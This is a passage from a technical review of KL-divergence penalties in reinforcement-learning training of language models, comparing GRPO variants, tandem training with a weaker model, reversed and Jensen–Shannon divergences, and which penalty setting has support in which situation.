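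| Training | Policy alone, pass@4 | Policy and weaker model alternating, pass@4 | Weaker model's surprise per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 55.6% | 52.4% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, stopped at step 120 | 53.1% | 50.6% | 0.114 |
| GRPO with β = 0.001 | 55.2% | 52.1% | 0.131 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 50.2% | 49.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.118 |

The last column is the average negative log-probability that the weaker model assigns to the policy's tokens, so a lower number means more predictable text. Only the larger of the two penalties made the text more predictable, and it greatly reduced accuracy. Stopping ordinary GRPO at step 120 made the text just as predictable and reduced accuracy by less than half as much, although each score is uncertain by about two points.

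The measure also favours the penalty, because the weaker model's surprise equals the policy's KL divergence from that model plus the policy's entropy, both per token. A strong penalty directly reduces the first term. Solving problems together is a more independent test, and β = 0.1 scored lowest in the table on it. Tandem training did best because it rewarded the policy for text that the weaker model could continue. This result does not show whether people would also find that text easier to follow.

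### Measuring distance the other way round

If the ordinary penalty preserves too little variety, one response is to change its divergence rather than remove the penalty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that the usual KL(π, π_ref) narrows the policy, but that without a penalty, nothing stops the policy from losing old knowledge. They recommend KL(π_ref, π) or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

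The difference is clearest in the earlier case of a policy that drops a method found in 5% of the reference model's correct solutions. Suppose the method is geometry, and it becomes steadily rarer while nothing else changes:

| Share of solutions that use geometry | KL(π, π_ref) | KL(π_ref, π) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.0005% | 0.05 | 0.41 |

The usual divergence levels off, while the reversed one keeps growing. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that both penalties, at the exact optimum, preserve the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers. Any advantage of one over the other must therefore come from how they behave when training doesn't reach that optimum.

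Li's method also draws answers from the initial model and uses them throughout training, so it can raise the probability of solutions that the policy has stopped producing. Reusing these answers also removes the need to keep a reference model running. The experiments in *The Choice of Divergence* cover Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and SQL. The method beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k, and reduced the loss of other skills.

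The source of the samples may matter more than the choice of divergence. GRPO's usual K3 loss already follows the gradient of KL(π_ref, π) at each token, but the text leading up to that token comes from the policy. The loss can therefore do little to preserve a solution method once the policy has stopped writing its opening steps. In Shah's experiments, K3 in the loss did worse on unfamiliar subjects than K1 in the reward, which follows the usual divergence, KL(π, π_ref). Those tests measured average accuracy, not coverage over many attempts, so they do not directly contradict Li and colleagues, but they suggest that reversing the divergence is not enough without answers from the original model. In the CoKL experiments on forgetting, most of the benefit also came from training on stored answers.

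### Where each choice has support

The type of reward and the age of the samples account for much of the disagreement between recipes:

| Situation | Choice with the most support | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer checks, fresh samples | No penalty, or a very small one | Most tests use mathematics |
| Exact answer checks, old samples | A small penalty in one of the two stable forms | No comparison with a limit on distance from the sampling policy |
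| Reward that recognises one of several good actions | A small penalty towards a model that has learned from demonstrations | Small differences on complete tasks |
| Checker worse than chance | A better checker | The theory of the penalty is untested |
| Entropy falling early | A penalty that fades, or working asymmetric clipping | No direct comparison of the two |
| Reasoning that a weaker model must continue | A reward for joint answers | One model and one subject |

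When a learned judge provides the reward, the older reasons for a KL penalty still apply, but so does the evidence that early stopping or reference resets can sometimes work as well or better. DeepSeek's experience suggests that a run that mixes exact and learned rewards should not use the same penalty coefficient β for both.

There is less evidence on how the starting model affects whether a penalty helps. NVIDIA's team had argued that a penalty suits a fine-tuned model better than one that has only been pretrained. In Shah's experiments, though, lower penalties worked better for both the pretrained Qwen and the fine-tuned Llama. It is more useful to ask whether the reference model already does well at things the reward does not check. The *GUI-Libra* reference model had learned from recordings of completed tasks, so staying near it preserved sensible behaviour that the reward did not measure.
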